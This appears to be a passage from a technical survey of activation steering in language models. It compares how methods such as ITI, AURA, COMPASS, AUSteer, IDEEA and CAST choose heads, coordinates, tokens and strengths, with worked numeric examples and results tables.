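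| Heads with the most accurate probes | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 2.41 |

Choosing single coordinates produced the most true answers, but many of them were uninformative, and cross-entropy nearly doubled. Editing a few heads was better than editing all of them, but the comparison did not include randomly chosen heads, so it does not show that probes are a good way to choose which heads to edit.

Det0 and AURA, both from Suau's group, score single coordinates. They take each coordinate's maximum over a text's tokens and check how well this value detects toxic text. Det0 measures this with average precision. It ranks the texts from the highest value to the lowest and calculates

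$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

where $n_+$ is the number of toxic texts and $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$th toxic text from the top. Each term is the share of toxic texts among all those ranked at least as high. Det0 then sets the $k$ coordinates with the highest average precision to zero, and the user has to choose $k$.

AURA uses AUROC instead and multiplies coordinate $m$ by a factor $c_m$:

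$$c_m = \begin{cases} 1 - 2(\mathrm{AUROC}_m - 0.5) & \text{if } \mathrm{AUROC}_m > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a coordinate's maxima are 6, 5, 3 and 2 in four toxic sentences and 4, 4, 1 and 0 in four harmless ones. If each toxic sentence is paired with each harmless one, the toxic sentence has the higher value in 12 of the 16 pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.75, and AURA halves the coordinate at every token, so an activation of 8 becomes 4. With an AUROC of 0.9 it would become 1.6, and with 0.55 it would become 7.2. The same coordinate has an average precision of 0.82, because the toxic sentences rank first, second, fifth and sixth. Det0 would set the coordinate to zero if its average precision were among the $k$ highest and would otherwise leave it unchanged. Suau and colleagues point out that AURA's gradual factor removes the need to choose $k$ or a strength.

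Scaling a coordinate towards zero can move it closer to its toxic values. If a coordinate is typically −1 in toxic text and −3 in harmless text, halving −3 gives −1.5, which is closer to −1. AURA also ignores coordinates that are lower in toxic text, even if they separate toxic from harmless text well.

### From separation to control

ITI, Det0 and AURA all rely on the same argument:

1. The component's activations differ between texts with the behaviour and texts without it.
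2. The model uses this difference to produce the behaviour.
3. Editing the component will therefore change the behaviour.

A separation score tests only the first premise, and that premise can hold for the wrong reason. If most of the problems a model solves are easy, a head that responds to difficulty will appear to detect correct answers.

The second premise can fail because information spreads through a transformer. Once a layer has added something to the residual stream, every later layer can read it, so a probe may find the same information in hundreds of heads when only a few of them affect the output. As a minimal example, let the output be $b = 2x_1$, and let a second coordinate, $x_2$, be a perfect copy of the label. Then $x_2$ has an AUROC of 1, but adding 5 to it does nothing. Adding 5 to $x_1$ raises the output by 10, even if $x_1$ has an AUROC of only 0.7. More generally, a small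 edit $\Delta x$ changes the output by about

$$\Delta b \approx \frac{\partial b}{\partial x}\,\Delta x$$

Separation is how much $x$ differs between the classes relative to its usual variation. It gives no information about the derivative, which is how strongly the output responds to changes in $x$.

The conclusion may not follow even when both premises hold. An edit of 15 standard deviations takes a head far outside its normal range, and later layers may then respond differently than they do on ordinary text. Other heads may carry the same information and outweigh the edit. The argument also does not cover components that could produce the behaviour but are inactive in both sets of source texts.

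Li and colleagues compared several directions within the selected heads and found that the probe's weights, which they describe as the direction that best separates true from false answers, steered worse than the difference of means. The probe's weights raised the score from 30.5% to 34.8%, whereas the difference of means raised it to 42.3%. Similarly, the best detectors in Agarwal's benchmark were not the best for steering.

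### Scoring heads by their effect on the output

One alternative is to learn the selection together with the edit, as LinEAS can. Another is to estimate how editing each head would change the output. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) do this for mathematical problems. They prompt a model to answer each problem without intermediate steps and mark the answer right or wrong. For every head $h$, they take the activation at the last prompt token and compute the difference between its mean over problems the model got right and its mean over those it got wrong. They scale this difference to length 1 to get the head's direction $\theta_h$.

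Up to this point the method is close to ITI. The new part is the score:

$$s_h = u^\top \delta_h, \qquad \delta_h = W_O^h\,\sigma_h\theta_h, \qquad u = W_U^\top(p_+ - p_-)$$

The matrix $W_O^h$ maps the head's output into the residual stream, so $\delta_h$ is what an edit of strength 1 adds there. The vectors $p_+$ and $p_-$ give the frequency of each first token in right and wrong answers, respectively. The matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into a score for each token, and its transpose converts the difference in frequencies into a direction $u$ in the residual stream. A head scores highly if editing it makes the model more likely to start an answer with a token that is more common in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

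For example, let $u$ = (2, −1). A head with $\delta$ = (1, 2) scores 0, and a head with $\delta$ = (1, −1) scores 3. COMPASS would choose the second head even if the first had a far more accurate probe.

The score treats $\delta_h$ as if it reached the output unchanged. This approximation is more realistic near the end of the model, so Dutta and colleagues consider only a band of late layers and edit the eight best heads there. In the search they illustrate, the best band was the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and the last two layers of Qwen3-4B. The table shows percent accuracy on two sets of word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, and on MATH-500, a harder set of 500 problems.

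| Model | Benchmark | No steering | ITI | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
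| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

Dutta and colleagues highlight two losses on MATH-500 under ITI's selection rule, which took the eight heads with the most accurate probes from anywhere in the model. Llama fell from 40.8% to 23.6% and Qwen from 53.8% to 30.6%. These starting scores are slightly lower than those in their results table. COMPASS improved on the unsteered model in all nine cases.

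The heads with the best probes may still be useful despite these losses. Dutta and colleagues tested ITI at strengths from 8 to 32 and reported the best result, which was a loss of about 20 points. Accuracy has to return to the unsteered level as the strength approaches zero, so even the weakest edit they tested was too strong for these heads. Weaker edits might have helped a little or done nothing.

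The heads also differed in depth, since COMPASS chose from the last layers while ITI could choose from any layer. On MATH-500, eight random heads from COMPASS's band reached 41.1%, compared with 45.0% for the selected heads and 40.8% for the unsteered model. This supports choosing heads by COMPASS score rather than at random, although the gap is only about 20 problems out of 500. It doesn't show whether the score selects better heads than probes do. Ranking the heads in the same band by probe accuracy would test that directly.

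COMPASS appears to raise accuracy by getting the model to work through the problem before answering. In Dutta and colleagues' example, right answers mostly began with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign, so heads that make "To" more likely score higher. The steered model opens with a phrase such as "To find the total milk collected" and then works through the problem, although the prompt asked for a direct answer. Llama's average response on GSM8K grew from 93 to 143 tokens, and its accuracy matched the 83.4% it reached when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A useful control would be to start the answer with "To" and leave the activations unchanged. If accuracy rose just as much, the heads would matter only because they change the first word.

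### Probe-like selection against random heads

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) made the comparison missing from the ITI and COMPASS experiments. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic game of combining six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out every step of its search, marks where it backtracks, and solves about 71% of the problems.

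Linear probes easily detected whether the model would succeed. Their AUROC was above chance early in the search and reached about 0.94 by the end. Part of this rise is expected because, late in the search, the model has usually found a solution or failed. A probe at that point may be detecting the result of the reasoning, and changing the model's representation of that result can't improve the reasoning that led to it.

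Steering had almost no useful effect. On 256 problems, the difference of means corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four right ones, while probe directions applied to all 22 available heads corrected three and spoiled seven. The researchers also used 512 problems to compare heads chosen for the separation between their class means with heads chosen at random, tuning the strength separately for each. Neither choice consistently improved the final answers or the model's next step, and the heads chosen for separation did not consistently do better than the random ones.

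This is weak evidence against separation as a selection rule, because no other approach worked either. Nwadike and colleagues also optimised some vectors directly to make correct final answers more likely, without using a separation score. These vectors corrected five answers but made three correct ones wrong. If no choice of heads helps, comparing two ways of choosing them is unlikely to reveal a difference. The experiment is better evidence against the second premise, since a model can carry a clear signal of success that can't be used to produce success, at least by adding a vector.

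COMPASS produced large gains with a similar signal, probably because its models could improve by writing out their working, which the prompt had discouraged. The small arithmetic model always writes out its working, so it could not improve in this way.

### Editing single coordinates

A method that selects whole heads edits every coordinate in them. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that this is too coarse because a head or feed-forward block mixes useful coordinates with irrelevant and harmful ones. Their reasoning starts from the multiplication of an activation vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$:

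$$Wx = \sum_i x_i\,W_{:,i}$$

Each coordinate $x_i$ multiplies its own column $W_{:,i}$. Different columns make different next tokens more likely, so editing a whole vector strengthens the effects of helpful and harmful columns together.

Feng and colleagues tested the effect of single coordinates on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by editing one coordinate at a time. In one head of Llama-2-7B-Chat, they tried every fourth coordinate. Editing the whole head with SADI, an earlier method that scales activations, raised accuracy from 70.52% to 73.70%. Editing coordinate 84 alone raised it to 74.53%, while editing some other coordinates lowered it. Editing four helpful coordinates together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones reduced the gain. They found the same pattern in other heads and in feed-forward blocks.

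The variation among coordinates is convincing, but the advantage of coordinate 84 is less so. It was the best of the 32 tried, and it answered only 27 more of the 3,270 questions correctly than SADI did. In the paper's example, it makes "yes" more likely on a question whose answer is "yes". A coordinate that makes "yes" more likely on every question could raise accuracy merely because the unsteered model answers "no" too often. Reporting accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no" would show whether this happened.

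Feng and colleagues also multiplied single coordinates by up to 100,000 and found that the output settled into a fixed pattern that differed between coordinates. This would happen with almost any coordinate, because one enormous term outweighs everything else in the residual stream. The experiment shows which tokens a column makes more likely, but not how the model uses the coordinate at normal values.

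Their method, AUSteer, selects coordinates with a score called activation momentum. The source texts come in $N$ pairs, usually the same question with a right and a wrong answer. For each coordinate, the method counts how often the value is higher in the right version and how often it is lower:

$$r_i^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(x_{i,j}^{+} > x_{i,j}^{-}\big), \qquad r_i^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(x_{i,j}^{+} < x_{i,j}^{-}\big)$$

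The score is the larger of the two shares. It measures class separation, much as AUROC does, but compares each text only with its partner. It counts pairs and ignores the size of the differences, so scores can be compared between layers whose activations differ in scale. AUSteer takes the $k$ highest-scoring coordinates in the model and multiplies each by $1 + \gamma_i$, where $\gamma_i = \alpha r_i^{+}$ if the coordinate is usually higher in right answers and $\gamma_i = -\alpha r_i^{-}$ otherwise.

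Feng and colleagues justify the score with the first-order approximation given earlier, in which the change in output is the derivative times the change in the coordinate. They infer that a coordinate with positive momentum favours the right answer. That follows only if the derivative is also positive. Momentum does not measure the derivative, so the calculation only assumes that the derivative is positive.

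The results are nevertheless good. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three commonsense benchmarks and two sets of maths problems.

| Method | Coordinates edited | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 56.01 | 78.21 | 78.64 |
| ITI | 2 to 64 whole heads | 58.97 | 81.17 | 80.16 |
| CAA | 3,584 or 4,096 | 58.47 | 81.11 | 80.63 |
| SADI | 2 to 64 whole heads | 59.49 | 82.05 | 80.80 |
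| AUSteer, attention heads | at most 100 | 59.64 | 82.83 | 83.21 |
| AUSteer, feed-forward blocks | at most 100 | 61.34 | 83.96 | 81.50 |

Tuning does not seem to explain the gains. When Feng and colleagues chose $k$ and $\alpha$ on only 100 validation examples, the Llama average fell from 61.34% to 61.03%. On general user requests, AUSteer improved Llama's win rate against its own unsteered responses by 22 points, and SADI improved it by 13.5.

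AUSteer edits few coordinates but changes them heavily. The best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 8 to 100. With $\alpha = 50$ and $r_i^{+} = 0.8$, the method multiplies a coordinate by 41. Feng and colleagues describe their approach as steering less, which is true of the number of coordinates but may not be of the total change to the residual stream.

Such strong scaling also undermines the explanation of why the method works. If a coordinate is usually higher in right answers but currently negative, multiplying it by 41 makes it much lower when it should be higher. If it is usually lower in right answers and $r_i^{-}$ is 0.8, the factor is −39, so the edit reverses the coordinate's sign, although Feng and colleagues say that scaling preserves it. Unless most of the selected coordinates keep the same sign in all texts, the gains must come partly from something other than moving coordinates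 towards their values in right answers.

A test on Gemma-2-9B compared different ways of selecting and editing coordinates in feed-forward blocks:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 78.21 |
| Random coordinates | 79.08 |
| Coordinates with the largest average difference | 83.12 |
| Activation momentum | 83.96 |
| Activation momentum, with a fixed shift instead of scaling | 82.05 |
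| Activation momentum, with the same strength for all coordinates | 83.04 |

Random coordinates gave only 15% of the full gain. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that selecting coordinates by separation works better than selecting them at random. Depth could still explain part of the difference, because most of the selected coordinates lie in middle or late layers. If the random ones came from the whole model, many would have been in early layers, where steering tends to have little effect. Drawing random coordinates from the same layers as the selected ones would control for depth.

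Choosing single coordinates worked for AUSteer but damaged the model in Li and colleagues' experiment, probably because the two procedures are very different. Li and colleagues edited as many coordinates as ITI's selected heads contain, and chose them by their weights in one large probe. When several coordinates carry the same information, a probe can divide the weight among them almost arbitrarily, so a large weight doesn't necessarily identify the coordinate that separates the classes best. AUSteer scores each coordinate separately and edits at most 100.

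### A separate direction for each input

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, choose heads as ITI does but use a different steering direction. They rank the heads by probe accuracy and edit the top ones, up to a total of one to three times the number of heads in a layer. They argue that if a head's probe is no better than chance, the difference of means there is mostly noise, so adding it harms the model without producing the behaviour.

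The argument is stronger for ITI than for some other methods because ITI scales every direction to length 1 and then multiplies it by the head's standard deviation. A head that barely separates the classes therefore gets as large an edit, relative to its usual variation, as a head that separates them clearly. This may be why editing all heads worked poorly for Li's group. If the edit were a plain difference of means, it would be small at uninformative heads, and leaving them out would matter less. If so, separation is useful for filtering out heads with meaningless directions, even if it is a poor way to rank the rest.

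IDEEA replaces the single direction at each head with several. It divides the activations of texts with the property into two to six clusters and does the same for texts without it. It then pairs the clusters one to one and takes the difference between the centres of each pair. Of all possible pairings $V$, it uses the one whose directions $v_i$ are most alike:

$$V^* = \arg\max_{V}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

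During generation, the method chooses among these directions using the head's current activation $a$. One version picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to $a$,

$$\left\|v - \frac{v^\top a}{\|a\|^2}\,a\right\|$$

One version picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to $a$, aiming to change the meaning of the activation as little as possible. If $a$ = (3, 0) and the available directions are (2, 1) and (1, 2), their perpendicular components are 1 and 2, so it picks (2, 1). This rule can also pick a direction that points against $a$, since (−2, 1) has a perpendicular component of 1 too. The other version picks the direction attached to the nearest cluster.

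Wang and colleagues tested truthfulness on six models and three other tasks on Llama-3-8B. In the dictator game, a model divides money between itself and a partner, and the score measures how closely its choices follow a trait such as self-interest or concern for the total payoff. The table gives averages calculated from their results and uses the perpendicular version of IDEEA.

| Task | No steering | CAA | ITI | IDEEA |
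|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Dictator game, four traits | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turning left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Safe responses to malicious prompts | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The nearest-cluster version did better on malicious prompts, with 0.85. IDEEA and ITI rank heads the same way, so IDEEA's lead comes mainly from its directions and is little evidence of whether probe accuracy is a good way to choose heads.

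On Llama-2-7B, ITI lowered the TruthfulQA score from 0.57 to 0.51. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more refusals, such as "I have no comment", but in their breakdown, refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers, while uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37.0% to 45.1%. ITI must therefore have produced many uninformative answers that were not refusals, which could mean the edit was too strong.

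### Where separation is an adequate guide

Selecting heads by separation has worked best for behaviours that show in the wording or stance of an answer. ITI improved the average score on all four of Wang and colleagues' tasks, which cover truthfulness, social preferences (the dictator game), political stance and safety. But CAA, which edits a whole layer rather than selected heads, matched ITI on truthfulness and the dictator game and beat it on political stance. On these tasks, steering the heads with accurate probes works, but there is little evidence that it works better than steering a well-chosen layer.

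The evidence for choosing single coordinates is stronger on commonsense questions, where the model chooses between given answers. Feng and colleagues included these benchmarks in their random control, and selecting by separation clearly beat it, though the doubt about depth still applies.

Results for mathematics conflict. On SVAMP, Dutta and colleagues found that ITI lowered accuracy by 11 to 37 points, whereas Feng and colleagues found gains of 0.7 to 1.3 points, or two to four of 300 questions. The two studies used different models, prompts, strengths and source texts. Feng and colleagues compared a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, so the problem's difficulty largely cancels out. Dutta and colleagues compared problems the model had solved with problems it had not, so a head's activations could separate the two groups by difficulty alone.

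The attention-head version of AUSteer, which uses paired answers, raised SVAMP accuracy by 1.7 to 7.7 points. So in mathematics, how well a head's activations separate right answers from wrong ones can be a usable guide to choosing heads, when the source texts differ only in whether the answer is right. When the label is instead whether the model will succeed, neither probe accuracy nor the distance between class means has reliably identified heads that help the model succeed.

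## Choosing the tokens to edit

Steering requires choosing which tokens to edit, as well as which layers, heads and coordinates. Methods commonly edit all prompt tokens, only the last prompt token, all output tokens, or all prompt and output tokens. CAA edits all tokens after the user's prompt, which is close to editing all output tokens. Editing only output tokens cannot change the first output token, because the model predicts it from the activations of the last prompt token.

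### How one edit reaches later tokens

An attention head computes a key $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a value $u_j = W_V h_j$ from each token's activation $h_j$. The token that the model is currently processing supplies a query $q$, and the head's output is a weighted average of the values:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j u_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. A token's key determines how much attention the token receives, and its value determines what the token passes on.

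Programs that run language models usually store the keys and values of all processed tokens to avoid computing them again. Adding $s\,v$ to one token's activation changes its key by $s\,W_K v$ and its value by $s\,W_V v$ in the layers that take the edited activation as input. These changes stay in storage, so they can affect every later token even if the program made the edit only once. The edit may also change the next word, which becomes part of the context for all later words.

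If the edit left the attention weights unchanged, it would shift the head's output by

$$\Delta o = s\,w_S\,W_V v$$

where $w_S$ is the share of attention that goes to edited tokens. The table gives this share for a 30-token prompt, assuming that all tokens attract equal attention.

| Edited tokens | Share after 10 output tokens | Share after 90 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 75% | 25% |
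| Last prompt token | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| All output tokens | 25% | 75% |
| All tokens | 100% | 100% |

When a method edits every output token, the share grows as the text gets longer. The effects also accumulate, because each new token is edited directly and is influenced by earlier edited tokens through attention. When a method edits only one token, the direct effect fades, and the behaviour may persist only through the text the model has already written. Real attention heads often attend mostly to a few tokens, so the last prompt token can matter much more than its share in the table suggests.

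### Why strengths are not comparable

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all four choices in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, using difference-of-means vectors for 100 concepts. For each choice, they looked for the lowest strength at which most outputs became corrupted, meaning nonsensical or very repetitive. They capped outputs at 32 tokens.

| Edited tokens | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
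|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Gao and colleagues call these values maximum steering factors but define them as breakdown points, so the largest usable strength must be lower. The values are round and each covers two layers, so they are probably rough.

The number of edited tokens explains only part of the pattern. Editing the whole prompt lowers the breakdown point by a factor of 10 to 16 compared with editing only its last token, but editing up to 32 output tokens doesn't lower it. Last-token edits and output edits both leave most of the prompt intact, and their limit may be the strength at which an edit ruins the prediction made at the edited token itself. Adding output edits to prompt edits lowers the breakdown point from 5 to 3. If the two kinds of damage were additive, the breakdown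 point for Gemma would be about 4.5, so they may reinforce each other, although a coarse search could also explain the difference.

A strength of 4 is therefore mild when the method edits only the last prompt token, but beyond the breakdown point when it edits all tokens. Comparing positions at the same strength would mostly compare weak edits with strong ones.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive an approximate exchange rate. Suppose that one method edits a set of tokens $S$ at strength $\lambda$ and another edits only token $j$ from that set. The two have about the same effect on a head's output if the second uses the strength

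$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

If ten edited tokens attract equal attention, an edit to just one of them must be ten times as strong to match their combined effect. If two tokens are edited and $j$ receives a quarter of their combined attention, an edit to $j$ alone must be four times as strong. The match is exact only if the edits leave the attention weights unchanged. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared an edit of 128 tokens at strength 0.1 with single-token edits at several strengths, and the single-token edit at strength $\beta^*$ came closest to reproducing the attention output of the 128-token edit.

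The exchange rate differs between heads and changes with each query, so no single number converts strengths for a whole model. The rate also covers only the effect that passes through attention. The ratio of 10 in Gemma would be consistent with the last token receiving a tenth of all attention to the prompt, but the ratio is based on breakdown points, which measure damage, and damage may not follow the same rule.

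### Editing parts of a multilingual prompt

Kirtane and Huang used prompts with English worked examples followed by a question in another language. They compared editing only the examples, only the token at the boundary after them, only the question, and the whole prompt. Editing only the examples gave the best average accuracy.

A likely reason is that the question is already in the target language, so only the examples need steering. A comparison with translation fits this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 66.1% of the maths problems when it first translated the examples itself, and 65.9% when it was steered at a position chosen separately for each language. Translation took an average of 324 extra tokens per question. Steering did worse in Basque, however, where it reached 36.9% compared with 45.2% for translation.

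The comparison of positions probably put the boundary token at a disadvantage. Kirtane and Huang tried the same strengths, from 0.5 to 3, at every position, but a single token may need a much stronger edit than a long set of examples. On XNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the selected strength was 3, the highest available, for all 14 languages, so a wider range might have changed the results for other positions too.

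### When one edited token can replace a prompt token

Adding an instruction to a prompt also works through stored keys and values. Zhu and Zhu ask when editing an existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt.

Let $t$ be the last token of the original prompt and $p$ the added token. Without $p$, the edited token has to contribute as much as $t$ and $p$ would together. Its attention weight must become $a_t + a_p$, and its value must become the weighted average of their values.

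For example, suppose $t$ has weight 1 and value 2, $p$ has weight 3 and value 6, and the other tokens have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1. With $p$ in the prompt, the head's output is (1 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 3. Without $p$, an edit that gives $t$ weight 4 and value 5 produces the same output, (4 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 3.

Zhu and Zhu's first theorem shows that such an edit exists if some direction $z$ changes how much attention $t$ attracts without changing its value:

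$$W_V z = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad q^\top W_K z \neq 0$$

The edit first moves the value to the required average and then uses $z$ to correct the attention weight. The condition is usually easy to meet, because a value has far fewer entries than the residual stream and many directions in the stream therefore leave the value unchanged. A second theorem extends the result to several prompt tokens and to several edited tokens that all receive the same vector.

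The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- They cover one head in one layer. A single vector may not be able to match several heads at once.
- The query and all other activations stay the same with the edit as with the added prompt. In a real model, both interventions change the activations that later layers receive.
- The calculation leaves out normalisation and the information about token order that models add to queries and keys.
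- The vector depends on the particular prompt, context and query, unlike an ordinary steering vector, which serves for many inputs.

The theorems therefore show that attention allows a local match, not that steering can replace prompting in a whole model.

The query changes with each token the model writes, so an edit that matched the prompt at one token may fail at the next. With one prompt token and one edited token, the match remains exact if the new query preserves both the attention to $p$ relative to $t$ and the factor by which the edit multiplies the attention to $t$. These are two constraints on a query that might have 128 entries.

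With $m$ prompt tokens and $k$ edited tokens, there can be up to $m + k$ constraints, because the relative attention among all these tokens has to stay the same. Editing more tokens can therefore add constraints, and it doesn't provide a backup, because every edited token gets the same vector and one edit can't correct for another when attention moves between them. If the query violates the constraints, the error is at most proportional to its distance from the nearest query that satisfies them.

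These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the result does not prove that editing more tokens always gives a worse match. In 100 examples on OLMo 3 7B, however, the error tended to grow with both the number of prompt tokens and the number of edited tokens. That test used the model's actual attention computation, including normalisation and token order.

### Steering only the start of a response

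Prefix steering applies an ordinary steering vector only at the last prompt token and, optionally, the first few output tokens. Zhu and Zhu tested it on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and ending a maths solution in either of two formats. They measured side effects by accuracy on MMLU-Pro or on the maths problems.

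Editing only one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by editing every output token, and it lowered accuracy less. Five tokens generally gave more control than one but lowered accuracy more. In one example, an edit at the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and the refusal continued without further steering. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal depends heavily on how a response starts.

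The theorems motivated these experiments but don't explain the results, because Zhu and Zhu steered with differences of means instead of the vectors constructed in the proofs. They call the two kinds of vector highly correlated in the main text but describe only partial alignment in the appendix.

The advantage over full steering may also be partly due to coarse tuning. For additive steering, Zhu and Zhu tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the activations, and chose the one that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy. These strengths are tenfold apart, so full steering might have done better at an untested strength such as 0.03. A finer search matters most for full steering, because its effects accumulate over the whole response.

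The results on the answer-format tasks are more surprising, because an edit at the start influenced the format of the final answer even though the model reasons through the problem first. The edit may have persisted in the stored keys and values, or it may have changed the opening words, which then influenced the rest. Zhu and Zhu's experiments do not distinguish between the two. Giving the steered opening to an unsteered model would test whether the words alone are enough to change the format.

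### Strengths that change along the text

A method can also vary the strength from token to token. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, do this to help models judge whether a syllogism is valid, whatever its subject. For "All flowers need water", a small trained network predicts the activation that the model would have for an abstract version such as "All X need Y". The method runs the model once to obtain this target $\hat a$ from the last token, then runs it again and moves each token's activation towards the target:

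$$a_t' = (1 - \alpha_t)\,a_t + \alpha_t\,\hat a, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha\,\frac{t - t_{\text{start}}}{T - t_{\text{start}}}$$

where $t_{\text{start}}$ is the token at which the syllogism begins and $T$ is the length of the sequence. Tokens before $t_{\text{start}}$ stay unchanged. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and a syllogism from token 20 to token 60, token 40 moves 40% of the way to the target and token 60 moves 80%.

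A rising strength makes sense here because the target summarises the whole syllogism, while the early tokens encode little of it. The method raised the average English score of six models from 58.1 to 97.0, where the score is accuracy with a penalty for relying on how believable the conclusion was. This gain comes from the whole method, including a separate target for each input, so it does not show whether the rising strength helped.

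During generation, it is more natural to reduce the steering strength as the response gets longer. Zhu and Zhu compared prefix steering with linear and exponential declines in strength. These schedules gave more control in some settings but did not consistently improve both control and accuracy.

### Steering only when the input calls for it

A schedule that depends only on position treats all inputs alike, although they may need different strengths. For each prompt, Gao and colleagues recorded the strength at which a concept first appeared in the output. Prompts with similar activation differences did not tend to need similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034).

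Some inputs need no edit at all. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2025), makes a yes-or-no decision about each prompt. It uses a condition vector $c$ to recognise the kind of prompt and a separate vector $v$ to produce the behaviour:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + s\,v & \text{if } \cos(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

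Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and $\theta$ is a threshold. The check and the edit can use different layers.

A hypothetical model with two coordinates shows the benefit. The first coordinate is high for harmful requests, and the second is the log-odds of refusal, so −3 means a 5% chance of refusing and 2 means 88%. The steering vector is (0, 5), the condition vector is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5.

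| | Harmful request | Question about bread |
|---|---|---|
| Activation without steering | (4, −3) | (1, −3) |
| Chance of refusal | 5% | 5% |
| After a constant edit | (4, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Chance of refusal | 88% | 88% |
| Similarity to the condition | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| After a conditional edit | (4, 2) | (1, −3) |
| Chance of refusal | 88% | 5% |

The constant edit makes the model refuse a harmless question about bread, while the conditional edit leaves the activation unchanged. Class-separation scores are well suited to choosing a condition, because the condition only has to detect the kind of prompt.

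A fixed threshold gives a request just below it no protection. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a factor that varies by layer and input. If $T(h)$ is the activation that some steering method would produce, the scaled edit has the general form

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\big(T(h) - h\big)$$

The factor $g(h)$ is large when the method detects the unwanted behaviour and small otherwise. With factors of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example, the chance of refusal would be 82% for the harmful request and 8% for the question about bread. In the toxicity experiments, the steering methods had a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving general ability with scaling than without it.

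An adaptive rule can still steer neutral prompts strongly. Zhu and Zhu tested the rule from Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT, unrelated to Activation Transport), which sets the strength to $12\,(1 - p)$, where $p$ is a probe's score for the wanted behaviour. If the probe gave the bread question a refusal score of 0.05, the strength would be 11.4, close to the maximum of 12, because the strength rises as the refusal score falls, even when refusal would be inappropriate.

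They also tested Dynamic Activation Composition (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024), which compares the next-token probabilities with and without a trial edit. It sets the steering strength to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ, up to a maximum of 2. The method therefore steers weakly where the edit would change little, but it steers strongly when a trial edit turns an answer about bread into a refusal, because that changes the probabilities a great deal.

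Other methods control edits more finely. Activation Transport can leave individual activation values unedited when they fall outside the observed range, and clustered transport maps can apply a different edit to each token.

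## Transporting each coordinate separately

Activation Transport edits each coordinate separately. For each one, Rodríguez and colleagues collect two sets of pooled values. The source values come from texts that lack the wanted property, such as toxic sentences, and the target values come from texts that have it. The edit should move the source values so that their distribution matches that of the target values. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics, looks for the way to do this that moves the values as little as possible overall.

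### Matching sorted values

Suppose a coordinate has source values 0, 2 and 4 and target values 5, 6 and 7, and we want to match them so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. Sending 0 to 5, 2 to 6 and 4 to 7 gives 25 + 16 + 9 = 50. Sending 0 to 7 and 4 to 5 instead gives 49 + 16 + 1 = 66.

Matching the values in sorted order is always cheapest. If $a_1 < a_2$ are two source values and $b_1 < b_2$ two target values, crossing the pairs raises the cost by

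$$2(a_2 - a_1)(b_2 - b_1)$$

which is positive. In the example this is 2 × 4 × 2 = 16, the difference between the two totals. Uncrossing pairs therefore lowers the cost until everything is in order.

For distributions instead of short lists, the same rule reads

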